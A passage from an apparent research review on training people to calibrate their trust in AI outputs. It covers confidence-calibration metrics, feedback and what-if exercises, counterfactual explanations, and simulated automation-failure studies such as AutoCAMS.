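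Suppose she judges 20 notes. On ten she is 90% confident and gets seven right, and on the other ten she is 60% confident and gets six right. Her ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. If she had instead given 65% confidence for every note, her ECE would be zero, because 13 of her 20 verdicts were right. But she could not use those ratings to decide which notes to reread.

A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), covers this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The identical ratings give 0.5, which is chance, and her varied ratings give about 0.55, which is hardly better. She needs a higher AUC to spend her limited checking time on the right notes.

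Raka and colleagues offer no outcome data and state that their framework needs empirical validation. Nobody has yet shown that trainees who follow it catch more errors, or that any improvement lasts for months. The principle has some support. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite research in which feedback on people's confidence judgments made them better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. They also report that researchers disagree about whether such skills are general or tied to a subject. If they are tied to a subject, a doctor who has learned how well she reviews notes may still not know how well she reviews an AI's reading of an ECG.

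### Feedback on how people use the assistant

The predict-and-compare exercise requires someone who knows where the errors are, and such a person is rarely available during ordinary work. Software can more easily record what a person asked an AI to do. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback based on such records in a study of 704 adults in the UK.

Participants practised ten problems in fraction arithmetic and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised alone. The other four had an LLM assistant that explained how to approach each problem but gave the complete answer only to people who asked for it. After each problem, two of these groups read a short note about how they had used the assistant, how that had affected their practice, and something to watch for on the next problem. An LLM wrote the notes from each person's chat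 record, under instructions not to praise or blame anyone or tell them to use the assistant less. Two groups, one of which also read the notes, earned points for correct answers. They got ten points if they had used only general guidance or no help, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer.

The feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the complete answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of getting a test question right (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The raw differences look smaller. Among people without the reward, the feedback reduced complete-answer requests from 18% of problems to 13% and raised test scores from 62% to 67%, about the level of people who had practised without AI (65%).

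The gain in test scores is somewhat uncertain. Maier and colleagues had registered in advance that they would test only for an improvement, and the result was significant on that test, but it would have narrowly missed significance on the more common two-sided test. The fall in requests looks more certain, because a simpler comparison of averages put it at five percentage points, with an interval from about one to nine.

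The reward made people consult the assistant less often overall, but the researchers detected no effect on requests for complete answers or on test scores. About as many people asked for at least one complete answer with the feedback as without it, but fewer then asked for another on the next problem (56% against 70%). People who received only the feedback didn't report detectably more mental effort than those who had the assistant alone.

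This is a change in control, but Maier and colleagues found no matching improvement in monitoring. Before the test, participants predicted their scores, and every group's average prediction was too low by between half a question and one question. The feedback had no detectable effect on these predictions or on how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones (the average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.76 in every group). Neither measure captures whether people knew how much work they had been handing over, which was the subject of the feedback. They may have become more aware of that without getting better at judging their arithmetic.

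Part of the effect could also come from embarrassment or from the pause that the feedback introduced. A person told that she read the working instead of doing it may take this as a mild reproach, however neutral the wording. The feedback also added a screen that she had to confirm before continuing, and no group saw a screen with neutral text for comparison.

The bigger limitation for calibrated trust is that nobody had to catch an AI error. When the researchers checked the assistant before the study, every number it gave in the final trials was correct. The study measured skill at fractions, which have definite answers, and tested people right after practice.

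### Self-monitoring in long interactions

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) is about the gradual changes that can occur when someone returns to the same chatbot for weeks. An exercise on separate notes or fractions can't capture these changes. For example, a person asks about a treatment, gets answers that fit how she framed the question, and asks narrower questions next time. Her confidence grows although she has learned nothing new, and she gradually stops checking. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call such unnoticed changes drift, and argue that it can happen even when every answer is accurate.

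They propose simple if–then rules for four moments:

- Before starting a task with real consequences, she decides whether the AI is acting as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and plans to consult an independent source as well.
- When an answer seems unusually smooth, or she feels very confident, she asks for the strongest counterargument or for the same content in another format.
- When she notices that she keeps rephrasing one question, or at a weekly review, she stops or asks for alternatives and reasons why her framing might mislead her.
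- Before acting on the AI's answer, she makes an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and for a serious decision she also waits.

The proposal draws on psychological research about forming plans and changing habits, but Lopez-Lopez and colleagues report no trial of these rules. They present testing as future work and want to know whether any benefit lasts through repeated use.

The rules triggered by starting a task, acting on an answer or reaching the end of the week would probably work better than the rule about smooth answers, because people can recognise those events without much insight. The rule about smooth answers depends on the same feelings that fluency distorts and, like a general warning about automation bias, would apply to nearly every output. Asking an LLM for a counterargument is risky by itself, because it can write a persuasive case against a correct answer, so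 an independent source is a better check.

### Does better self-monitoring improve discrimination?

The most direct evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who ran three studies on whether people rely on AI more appropriately when their self-confidence matches their accuracy. In the first, participants predicted people's incomes, rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. Those whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy tended to rely on the AI less appropriately.

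The second study removed the AI and compared three ways of correcting confidence. Participants considered the opposite of their answer, treated each answer as a bet, or received feedback on how well their confidence had matched their results. Considering the opposite and receiving feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy. People found considering the opposite more complex and mentally demanding, and liked it less. Feedback is therefore the more practical choice for a course.

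In the third study, people worked with the AI again. With calibrated confidence, they rejected fewer right suggestions and performed better overall, but overreliance was "not reduced", meaning they did not accept fewer wrong suggestions. Their acceptance of wrong suggestions could have stayed the same or risen slightly. If it stayed the same, their discrimination improved, because H rose while F did not. If it rose, they may simply have become readier to accept whatever the AI suggested.

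This lopsided result makes sense, because a person who knows her own answer is shaky has a reason to take advice but still doesn't know whether the advice is good. An overconfident doctor who learns her limits will stop dismissing correct suggestions, but she may also become less willing to contradict wrong ones. To catch wrong suggestions, she also needs to judge how competent the AI is on the case and how good her own check is, and calibrating her self-confidence doesn't train either skill.

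The evidence so far doesn't show that better self-monitoring helps people catch wrong AI outputs. Nor does it suggest that self-monitoring only adds effort, since Ma's participants made better decisions and Maier's learned a little more without reporting more strain. A direct test would give two groups the same notes with planted errors and show both the errors afterwards, but ask only one group to predict its results first. If that group then had a higher d′ on new notes, the gain would come from the prediction and comparison, because both groups would have had the same practice at finding errors.

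## What-if exercises

A doctor who monitors herself well may know that she is unsure, but that doesn't tell her what could be wrong with the answer on her screen. A what-if exercise directs her attention to the case. She imagines that something about it is different and works out what follows. Three practices go by this name or one like it, and they train different things:

- In an imagined failure, the person supposes that the AI's answer is wrong and looks for an explanation.
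- In a flip question, the person works out which change in the facts would change the right answer.
- In a counterfactual explanation, the AI shows the person which change in its input would change its output.

Flip questions and counterfactual explanations both involve changing a fact, but flip questions are about the world and counterfactual explanations are about the model. For example, if a model has learned to diagnose pneumonia partly from the brand of X-ray machine, using a different machine would change the model's output but not the patient's lungs.

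### Imagining that the AI is wrong

The idea behind what-if exercises comes from research in social psychology. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime to students who already supported or opposed it. Students tend to come away from such evidence more convinced of their existing views. This tendency weakened when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction, but telling them to be fair and unbiased made no difference. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, found that people judged their own accuracy better after writing down reasons why their answer might be wrong, but not after writing down reasons in its favour.

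Both experiments suggest that a specific question works better than a general instruction to be careful. With an AI output, the exercise could go like this:

1. The person reads the AI's answer and supposes that a reliable source has just told her it is wrong.
2. She writes down two or three ways this could have happened. At least one should concern what she told the AI, and at least one how the AI works.
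3. For each explanation, she names something she could look at that would confirm it or rule it out.
4. She makes the most telling of these checks, and accepts the answer if it holds up.

When the junior doctor's patient had atypical chest pain, the LLM listed muscular pain and anxiety first. In the exercise, she supposes that both are wrong and looks for an explanation. She may have typed in the symptoms but left out the subtle ECG changes, or the model may rank conditions by how common they are, which would put a rarer and more dangerous one further down. She can test the first explanation by adding the ECG findings and the second by ordering the troponin test that she delayed in the story. If the tests come back normal, she has a better reason than before to accept a harmless cause. Without the fourth step, the exercise would only train people to find fault.

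There is little direct evidence that what-if exercises improve how people rely on AI. In the study by Ma and colleagues, considering the opposite brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but they were questioning their own answers, without AI. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the group that imagined a step of the AI's plan changing or failing accepted more faulty outputs than any other group. That exercise differs slightly from considering the opposite, because people can think through the consequences of a failed step without asking whether the plan is sound.

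Software can also supply counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* found that showing them only when people's trust was high reduced overreliance at those moments by 10–23%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Showing them every time helped less. In one task, people with high trust who always saw them did worse than people who never saw any, perhaps because they had stopped reading them closely. A trainer might therefore teach people to use the exercise only when they are about to accept an important answer.

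### Asking which fact would change the right answer

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes an exercise for people who use an AI to judge whether evidence supports a claim. In its example, the claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, and the only evidence is a trial in which trained athletes performed better with the drink. The AI judges the evidence insufficient, which is right because the trial doesn't show how the drink affects people who don't train.

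In an ordinary exercise, the learner also has to say whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. If she trusts the AI, she can copy its answer, "insufficient", without reading about the trial. Her answer will be correct, and the trainer can't tell from it whether she did any thinking.

The flip task adds a question she can't answer by copying: if the findings stayed the same, which of these changes would alter the response the evidence justifies?

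- The trial was run in adults who don't exercise regularly.
- The trial was run in younger trained athletes.
- The trial lasted ten weeks instead of eight.
- The trial measured performance on a cycling test instead of a running test.

Only the first would, because the evidence would then support the claim. To choose, she has to compare the people in the trial with the people in the claim, which is the check the trainer wants her to practise. Knowing that the verdict is "insufficient" doesn't help her. The second option catches learners who have noticed that the participants matter but haven't worked out how.

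To build such an exercise, a trainer would:

1. choose one rule, such as that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied;
2. write a claim and some evidence so that this rule alone decides the answer;
3. show the AI's verdict and ask for the learner's own judgment;
4. ask the flip question;
5. give a correct explanation, from a source other than the AI, that names the rule;
6. repeat the exercise with evidence that supports the claim and evidence that contradicts it, so that learners can't succeed by always withholding judgment.

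The design depends on the AI giving a verdict without reasons. Most LLMs also give reasons, and if the AI added that the trial studied only athletes, the learner could copy that too. She could also paste the flip question into a chatbot. The trainer therefore has to control what the AI displays during practice. The trainer should also expect about one in four guesses to be right.

### What verification learning theory predicts

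The flip task is based on the theory that people who get a correct explanation after every claim learn mainly from the checks they make themselves. Trattner defines a check as an attempt to apply the relevant rule before reading the explanation. A failed attempt counts, but copying a correct answer from the AI does not. In the strict version of the theory, how much people learn from a check doesn't depend on what prompted it.

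People who practise with flip questions should therefore judge new claims better, months later and without the AI, than people who practised the ordinary task with the same AI. An AI that is always right may also teach people less than one they know to be fallible, because they have less reason to check it. Trattner calls this prediction the accuracy paradox. If it holds, telling learners that the AI sometimes errs should help in the ordinary task but add nothing in the flip task, where they have to check anyway.

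No data on people support any of this. The paper is an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its only results are simulations. In these, flip questions improved accuracy 90 days after practice by a median of 5.8 percentage points over the ordinary task, but the gain ranged from 1.3 to 13.9 points across the middle 80% of parameter settings. Simulated people checked 16% of claims in the ordinary task with an AI said to be always right, and all of them in the flip task. Trattner assumed that they would check every claim in the flip task, and the direction of the gain follows from the structure of the model. As he says, the simulations are not evidence that people learn this way.

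Trattner thinks his riskiest assumption is that all checks are equally valuable. People who doubt the AI might check more thoroughly or read the explanation more closely afterwards, in which case a warning about errors would help even in the flip task. The theory also assumes that people learn little from reading an explanation without first making a check. This is least plausible for novices, who often learn well from worked examples. The more they learn that way, the less they benefit from flip questions. Learners also need enough knowledge to attempt the check.

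Even if the prediction is correct, it covers only how well people judge claims without an AI, not how they rely on one. Trattner argues that if people check as often when they use an AI again, those with better judgment should override more of its wrong verdicts on the kinds of claims they practised, without overriding more of its right ones. That condition is doubtful for someone short of time, such as a doctor with six patients waiting.

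### Being shown what would change the AI's output

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested counterfactual explanations on a real clinical task. A therapist watches a video of a stroke survivor raising a wrist to the mouth, as if to drink, and scores the range of motion. In one example, the AI gives a score of 2, for a full range. The counterfactual explanation is that the score would drop to 0, for a limited range, if the measures of shoulder and elbow movement fell to certain values.

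To use this well, the therapist first scores the video herself. She then reads the AI's score and the change that would flip it, asks whether the same change would flip the correct score, and rewatches the movements involved. She has a specific reason to doubt the AI's score if it depends on a shoulder movement she considers irrelevant, and a reason to accept it if it depends on what she would have looked at herself.

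Seven therapists and ten laypeople each scored eight videos with a basic version of the software that showed only the features that most influenced the AI's scores. They scored eight more with a version that added the counterfactual explanations. With both versions, they gave their own score before seeing the AI's. Three of the AI's eight outputs were right and five were wrong.

Lee and Chew report that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21%, a figure that needs unpacking. It is the net fall in wrong decisions of every kind, 29 out of 136. People accepted 39 fewer wrong outputs, but they also rejected ten more right ones. Dividing by the number of wrong and right outputs that each group saw gives a clearer picture:

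| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 35 (31 points) | 28 of 50 (56 points) |
| Rise in right outputs rejected | 6 of 21 (29 points) | 4 of 30 (13 points) |

The laypeople seem to have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The therapists became warier of right and wrong outputs to almost the same degree, much like the graduates of course B in the earlier example. They made slightly fewer mistakes overall, but only because most of the test outputs were wrong. With an AI that is usually right, the same change in behaviour would have done harm.

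It is also unclear whether the explanations caused the whole difference. When the AI was wrong, seeing its output lowered laypeople's F1 scores, a common measure of accuracy, by 14.0 points with the counterfactual explanations and by 18.0 without them. For therapists, the drops were 2.8 and 8.6 points. These gaps of four and six points are hard to reconcile with the falls of 56 and 31 points in the share of errors accepted. One possible explanation is that people were already doing much better in the counterfactual condition before they saw the AI's output, perhaps because those videos were easier.

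The explanations added 18 seconds to an average decision of 57 seconds. They also lowered people's stated trust from about 74 to 45 out of 100, which Lee and Chew consider better calibrated because only 37.5% of the model's outputs were right. But they had picked the cases to include many errors. The model did far better on its full set of videos, so anyone who left the study with low trust in it would probably have underrated it when using it at work.

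Counterfactual explanations can also make people rely more on the AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared explanations that gave a single alternative value with ones that gave a range. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when key facts about the case were hidden. More reliance is an improvement only when the AI is right, so trainers can't assume that these explanations make people more careful or better calibrated.

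### Contrasting the right answer with a likely mistake

A contrastive explanation keeps the facts of the case fixed and compares two answers. For the patient with chest pain, it would give only the reasons to order a troponin test rather than discharge her with painkillers, whereas an ordinary explanation would list all the reasons to order the test.

Such an explanation is most useful if the rejected answer is one the person was tempted to give. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) therefore built a model to predict what an average person would choose. Their system finds the points on which this prediction differs from the AI's choice and has an LLM write them up as an explanation.

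The experiment had 628 participants, who did a task about recommending exercises. One group worked without AI and another saw ordinary explanations. The other three groups saw explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with the predicted human answer, a random answer, or the answer the participant had just given. People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer improved their own skill at the task significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. They also seemed to learn more than people who saw the contrast with a random answer, though that difference was only marginally significant.

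Asking people to answer first made no significant difference to accuracy or learning, but it left them feeling less competent and less in control than people who saw the predicted contrast straight away. When the aim is teaching, designers may therefore be able to get the benefit of a contrast without asking people to answer first.

The main result was a gain in skill. Buçinca and colleagues did not show an effect on reliance, which would have required giving people both right and wrong advice after the training.

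### An AI that questions the person's reasoning

In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) combine what-if questions for the person with answers from a model. The person makes a decision, selects the facts that support it and states her confidence. The system then looks for weaknesses in her argument, without ever revealing its prediction.

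It does this by adding and removing facts. For each fact she left out, it calculates

change = P(her decision | her facts + the new fact) − P(her decision | her facts)

where P is the probability that the model gives to her decision. Suppose she predicts that a house sold for more than $200,000 because of its living area and its kitchen. In an invented example, the model gives her prediction a probability of 70% on those two facts and 55% once it includes the age of the house. The change is −0.15. This exceeds the threshold of 0.04, so the system treats age as a missing point against her prediction.

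The system first asks her how her confidence would change if she took the age into account. It shows her the model's estimate only after that, next to a figure from past sales. It then questions facts that weaken her case and presents the best argument for a different price. She can revise her decision after each stage.

In the experiment, 402 people sorted houses into three price bands. Some worked alone, some received ordinary recommendations with explanations, some saw evidence for and against each price band, and some used the critical-thinking system. The AI was right about 80% of the houses.

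| | Ordinary recommendations | Critical-thinking system |
|---|---|---|
| Went along with the AI when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Departed from the AI when it was right | 20% | 28% |
| d′ (estimated from the averages) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| c (estimated from the averages) | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Overreliance fell and underreliance rose, both significantly. The estimates of d′ and c suggest that people hardly became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones and mostly agreed with the AI less. Over 40 houses, a user of the system would follow about one fewer wrong prediction and depart from two or three more right ones. Users' accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of any other group, including the people who worked alone.

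Overreliance also has an odd meaning here, because users of the critical-thinking system never saw the AI's prediction and could go along with it only by reaching the same answer themselves. Part of the fall in overreliance from 67% to 54% may come from hiding the prediction, which a designer could do without asking what-if questions. The group that saw evidence for and against each band provides a partial check, since the AI's prediction was hidden from them too. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they moved to its answer 39% of the time, compared with 24% for users of the critical-thinking system, so the questions probably had some effect of their own.

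Overreliance fell among people who knew something about the housing market, but there was no detectable difference among those who didn't. De Jong and colleagues found a similar limit with partial explanations. The questions were also tiring. Of 102 users, 75 preferred direct recommendations and 22 preferred the system. Some complained of information overload, and one wrote that the system "made me doubt my answers more".

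### Poor alternatives, needless doubt and borrowed questions

What-if exercises work only if the alternatives are good. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who listed ten thought the actual outcome was more inevitable than people who listed two, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there weren't many. A doctor who struggles to think of a tenth reason why the AI might be wrong could also become more convinced that it is right. This is why the procedure above stops at two or three.

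Machines sometimes produce poor alternatives too. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people tried to identify which of two AIs was flawed. Those who saw generated images of what-if situations succeeded far more often than those who saw the closest match from recorded games. The recordings didn't always contain a close match, and people in that group often reported being confused.

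A good alternative can still make someone doubt a correct answer, as happened to Lee and Chew's therapists and Tian's participants. Practice here therefore also has to include correct outputs. The flip task does this with the versions in which the evidence supports the claim.

The hardest problem for lasting training is getting learners to come up with the questions themselves. Tian's system chooses which fact the person should reconsider, and the trainer writes the options for a flip question. The learner practises answering in both cases, but at work she will have to notice by herself that the age of the house or the fitness of the participants matters. Trattner's model doesn't explain how people recognise which rule applies to an unfamiliar claim. A course could gradually hand this job to learners by having them write their own flip questions and compare them with an expert's, although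 nobody in these studies tried it.

An exercise that relies on the AI for its what-if questions also relies on the AI being right about them. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), a study of 160 people, examined the effect of giving correct AI advice with an incorrect explanation. People picked up flawed reasoning from the explanations and did worse at the task once the AI was gone. They had little reason to be suspicious because the advice was right. A trainer who uses AI-generated what-if explanations should have an expert check them, even for cases the AI gets right.

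### No delayed test of reliance

None of these studies measured a delayed effect on reliance. Lee and Chew recorded decisions while the explanations were on the screen. Tian and colleagues had people judge five houses without help at the end, but in the same session, which took a median of 25 minutes. They found no significant learning. Buçinca and colleagues looked only at short-term learning and recommend further research on whether it persists.

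Trattner's proposed experiment would wait months before testing people, but it would test them without the AI. He estimates that it would need about 530 people per group to show that warning learners about errors changes performance in the flip task by no more than two percentage points. Researchers could add a second block of claims in which the AI is back, some of its verdicts are wrong and nobody asks a flip question. That block would show whether people who have learned how to check an AI's verdict still do it.

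## Practising with an AI that fails

In what-if exercises, people imagine that the AI is wrong. A simulation lets them experience an actual error, at a moment the trainer has chosen and without anyone getting hurt. Trainers hope that people who have been misled by the AI once will check more carefully than people who have only heard that it could happen. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the most detailed tests of this idea, in a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft.

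### The AutoCAMS task

AutoCAMS simulates a life-support system that keeps the oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions in a spacecraft cabin within a target range. It runs by itself until something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or a sensor that gives false readings. An automated aid then helps the human operator to deal with the fault:

1. The aid raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis, such as a blocked oxygen valve.
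2. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays visible for ten seconds.
3. The operator orders a repair, which takes a minute.
4. If the repair was the right one, the alarm light turns green. If not, it stays red, and the operator has to control the system by hand until a correct repair is finished.

Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random. The operator can always check a diagnosis, but doing so takes time from these tasks. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention in this way.

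The participants were engineering students who had spent hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. The experimenters told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The experiments therefore compare a warning alone with a warning plus experience of a failure, rather than training with no training.

### A warning against an experience

In an experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) had the aid give some students wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it might fail. More thorough checking did not always prevent errors. In a 2008 paper by the same three researchers, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

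Bahner and colleagues then tried a different failure, a missed alarm. They trained 24 students on ten faults and analysed the results of 23. For about half of them, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. A missed alarm looks like a period without faults, and students can't learn from one they don't notice. So the students wrote down every fault they found, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

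In the test, the students worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Had experienced missed alarms | Had only been warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |
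| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The difference at the first missed alarm is too large to put down to chance, although the percentages represent only two people out of 11 and eight out of ten. The difference was gone at the second missed alarm because the warned group had improved. They had apparently learned from one missed alarm during the test what the others had learned in training.

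This suggests that a simulated failure mainly teaches people earlier what they would probably learn at work anyway, the first time the system failed and they noticed. In a hospital, that first failure could harm a patient, and a simulated one can take its place. The argument is weaker for failures that people never discover, since they can go on missing those for years without learning anything.

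It is less clear how the experience helped. Students who had experienced missed alarms opened more readings during quiet periods, which may explain the benefit. However, the students who noticed the first missed alarm had not been opening significantly more readings than those who overlooked it, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a real link. The experience may also have changed how students interpreted the readings they opened.

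### People learn about the failures they meet

The last row of the table matters most to a trainer. Students who had learned that the aid could fail to raise an alarm were no better than the others at catching a wrong diagnosis. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and about three quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair.

In the earlier experiment, by contrast, students who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more closely but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. That result came from an exploratory analysis, so Bahner and colleagues designed the experiment with missed alarms as a direct test. Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn about the particular failures they have met rather than learning that the system is fallible in general.

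Older research had found that distrust of one function of a system spreads to others. Here it didn't, which Bahner and colleagues regard as desirable. Lee and See call this functional specificity. But it also means that training has to cover every function people will rely on, and Bahner and colleagues recommend exposing trainees to the possible failures of each one.

Suppose a hospital trains its doctors with AI-written discharge summaries that contain invented findings. The doctors may become good at spotting these but still overlook an allergy that a summary leaves out. They can catch an invented finding by looking for the source of a statement in the summary, but to catch an omission they have to start from the patient's record, and nothing in the summary prompts them to do that.

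Students who overlooked a missed alarm were no more likely than others to follow the wrong diagnosis. The two kinds of error seemed unrelated, so a trainer can't use a test of one to identify people prone to the other.

The students' earlier checking helped predict who would follow the wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, when every diagnosis was right, the students who later caught the wrong one opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who later followed it opened 49%. If this holds elsewhere, a trainer could use verification scores to find people at risk before the AI makes a mistake.

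### One early failure, then two hours of work

A single failure may be enough to change behaviour. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested this in the second experiment of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with 88 students in four groups of 22. Two groups began with a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Every group then received either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or twenty in two hours, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

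| Right diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The combined difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 3 to 29 percentage points. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.049.

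Almost all of the difference comes from the shorter sessions, which the headline figures of 4.5% and 20.4% don't show. After twenty correct diagnoses, three people who hadn't seen the AI fail earlier followed its wrong diagnosis, as did two who had. These counts are too small to show whether the protection lasted two hours or wore off.

Manzey and colleagues had also expected a longer run of right answers to make people more careless, but they found no sign of this. Among people who had not experienced a failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after twenty right ones than after five, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

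In the longer sessions, the researchers tracked trust and checking over the two hours. Trust, measured on a ten-point scale, fell sharply after the early failure, then rose slowly as the aid continued to give correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one, although trust never reached the level of the group that had not experienced a failure. When the aid failed again at the end, trust fell less than it had the first time.

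People who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% in the other group, and this gap did not narrow significantly over the session. A trainer who used only a trust questionnaire would have thought the lesson was fading, even though these people were still checking nearly everything. But the difference in checking was only about five percentage points, and the two groups spent about the same time on their checks.

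*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported this experiment. Both papers describe the same 88 students, so they count as one study and don't confirm each other.

### Looking but not seeing

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Some of those 18 had opened every reading they needed and seen figures that contradicted the diagnosis. The fault wasn't especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid got it right.

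Eleven of the 18 had opened all the necessary readings and still missed the error. People who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed that something didn't fit. People who followed the wrong diagnosis spent as long on each reading as before, and seemed to look at the readings without taking them in.

The second experiment tested this explanation by stopping the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis. The experimenters then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened, and how the important values related to each other. Of the 11 people who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped part of the check, and four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. The other knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could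 give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 people who had caught the error, four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Three of the four people who checked the readings but still accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level. It had been much lower, but a standard flow would have fitted the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues take this as evidence that the three had not processed the reading. They may instead have taken it in, accepted the diagnosis, and then misremembered the reading to fit their decision. Questions asked after a decision can't rule this out. The reading times from the first experiment favour inattention, but the direct evidence comes from only four people.

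The finding means that training needs to teach people to judge the source as well as open it. A doctor can click on the ECG, glance at it and return to the AI's summary without having judged the trace. An exercise could make her judge it by having her write down what it shows before she compares it with the summary. The Berlin experiments didn't test this, but it would be easy to add to a simulation that already logs what people open.

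In the first experiment, the students opened an average of about 93.5% of the necessary readings when the aid was right, but 43% of the students still followed its first wrong diagnosis.

Even so, the aid did more good than harm in that experiment. Students who used it dealt correctly with almost all of the 18 faults it diagnosed correctly, and 57% of them dealt correctly with the one it got wrong. Overall, they got about 98% of the faults right, compared with about 91% for students without the aid. A course that frightened people out of using the aid would have left them worse off, unless the rare failure was far more serious than the other errors.

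### Does this contradict the 2010 review?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS results support the claim about instructions. Every participant was told that the aid could fail, but many still followed its first wrong diagnosis.

The review and the 2012 experiments disagree less about training than they appear to. Experiencing a failure made errors rarer but did not eliminate them. Two of the 44 students who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis followed the next one, and two of the 11 who had practised with missed alarms overlooked another. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the review and led the experiments, evidently saw no contradiction. The 2012 paper presents its findings as support for the review's theory and recommends that training designers consider giving trainees experience with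 failures.

Training may also look ineffective in some studies because people learn about one kind of failure and are tested on another. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, found something like this when they trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task. Depending on the group, the automatic system worked perfectly, misdiagnosed some faults or failed to detect some. A week later, everyone met one misdiagnosis and one undetected fault. People who had trained with undetected faults still showed very strong automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault.

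Another comparison should make trainers cautious about crediting the failures alone. The share of people who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis was about 74% in the experiment with missed alarms, 43% in the first experiment of 2012, and 20% in the second, among those who had not met an earlier failure. All of these people had received a warning. The difference between 74% and 20% is much larger than the drop that the early failure produced within a single experiment.

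The experiments used different versions of the task and different participants, so we can't be certain why their results differed, but skill is one possible explanation. Reichenbach and colleagues gave students about four hours of practice at diagnosing faults by hand, tested them in a 45-minute trial on another day, and accepted only those who passed. People who know the job thoroughly may find a check quick and its result obvious. If so, practising the underlying work could protect people as much as practising with a failing AI.

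### Choosing failures that show where a model is weak

If a trainer plants errors at random, the exercise may miss the failures that matter. Computer scientists have proposed choosing examples systematically, so that people learn on which kinds of cases a model performs well or poorly.

An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 60 of those errors are among 100 patients with a pacemaker. Staff who learn to reject the AI's answer for these patients and accept it for everyone else will reject 60 of the 100 wrong answers and only 40 of the 900 right ones. In the terms used earlier, H is 0.96, F is 0.40 and d′ is about 1.95, even though nobody has examined the answers themselves. Knowing where errors cluster gives people some discrimination even when wrong answers look the same as right ones.

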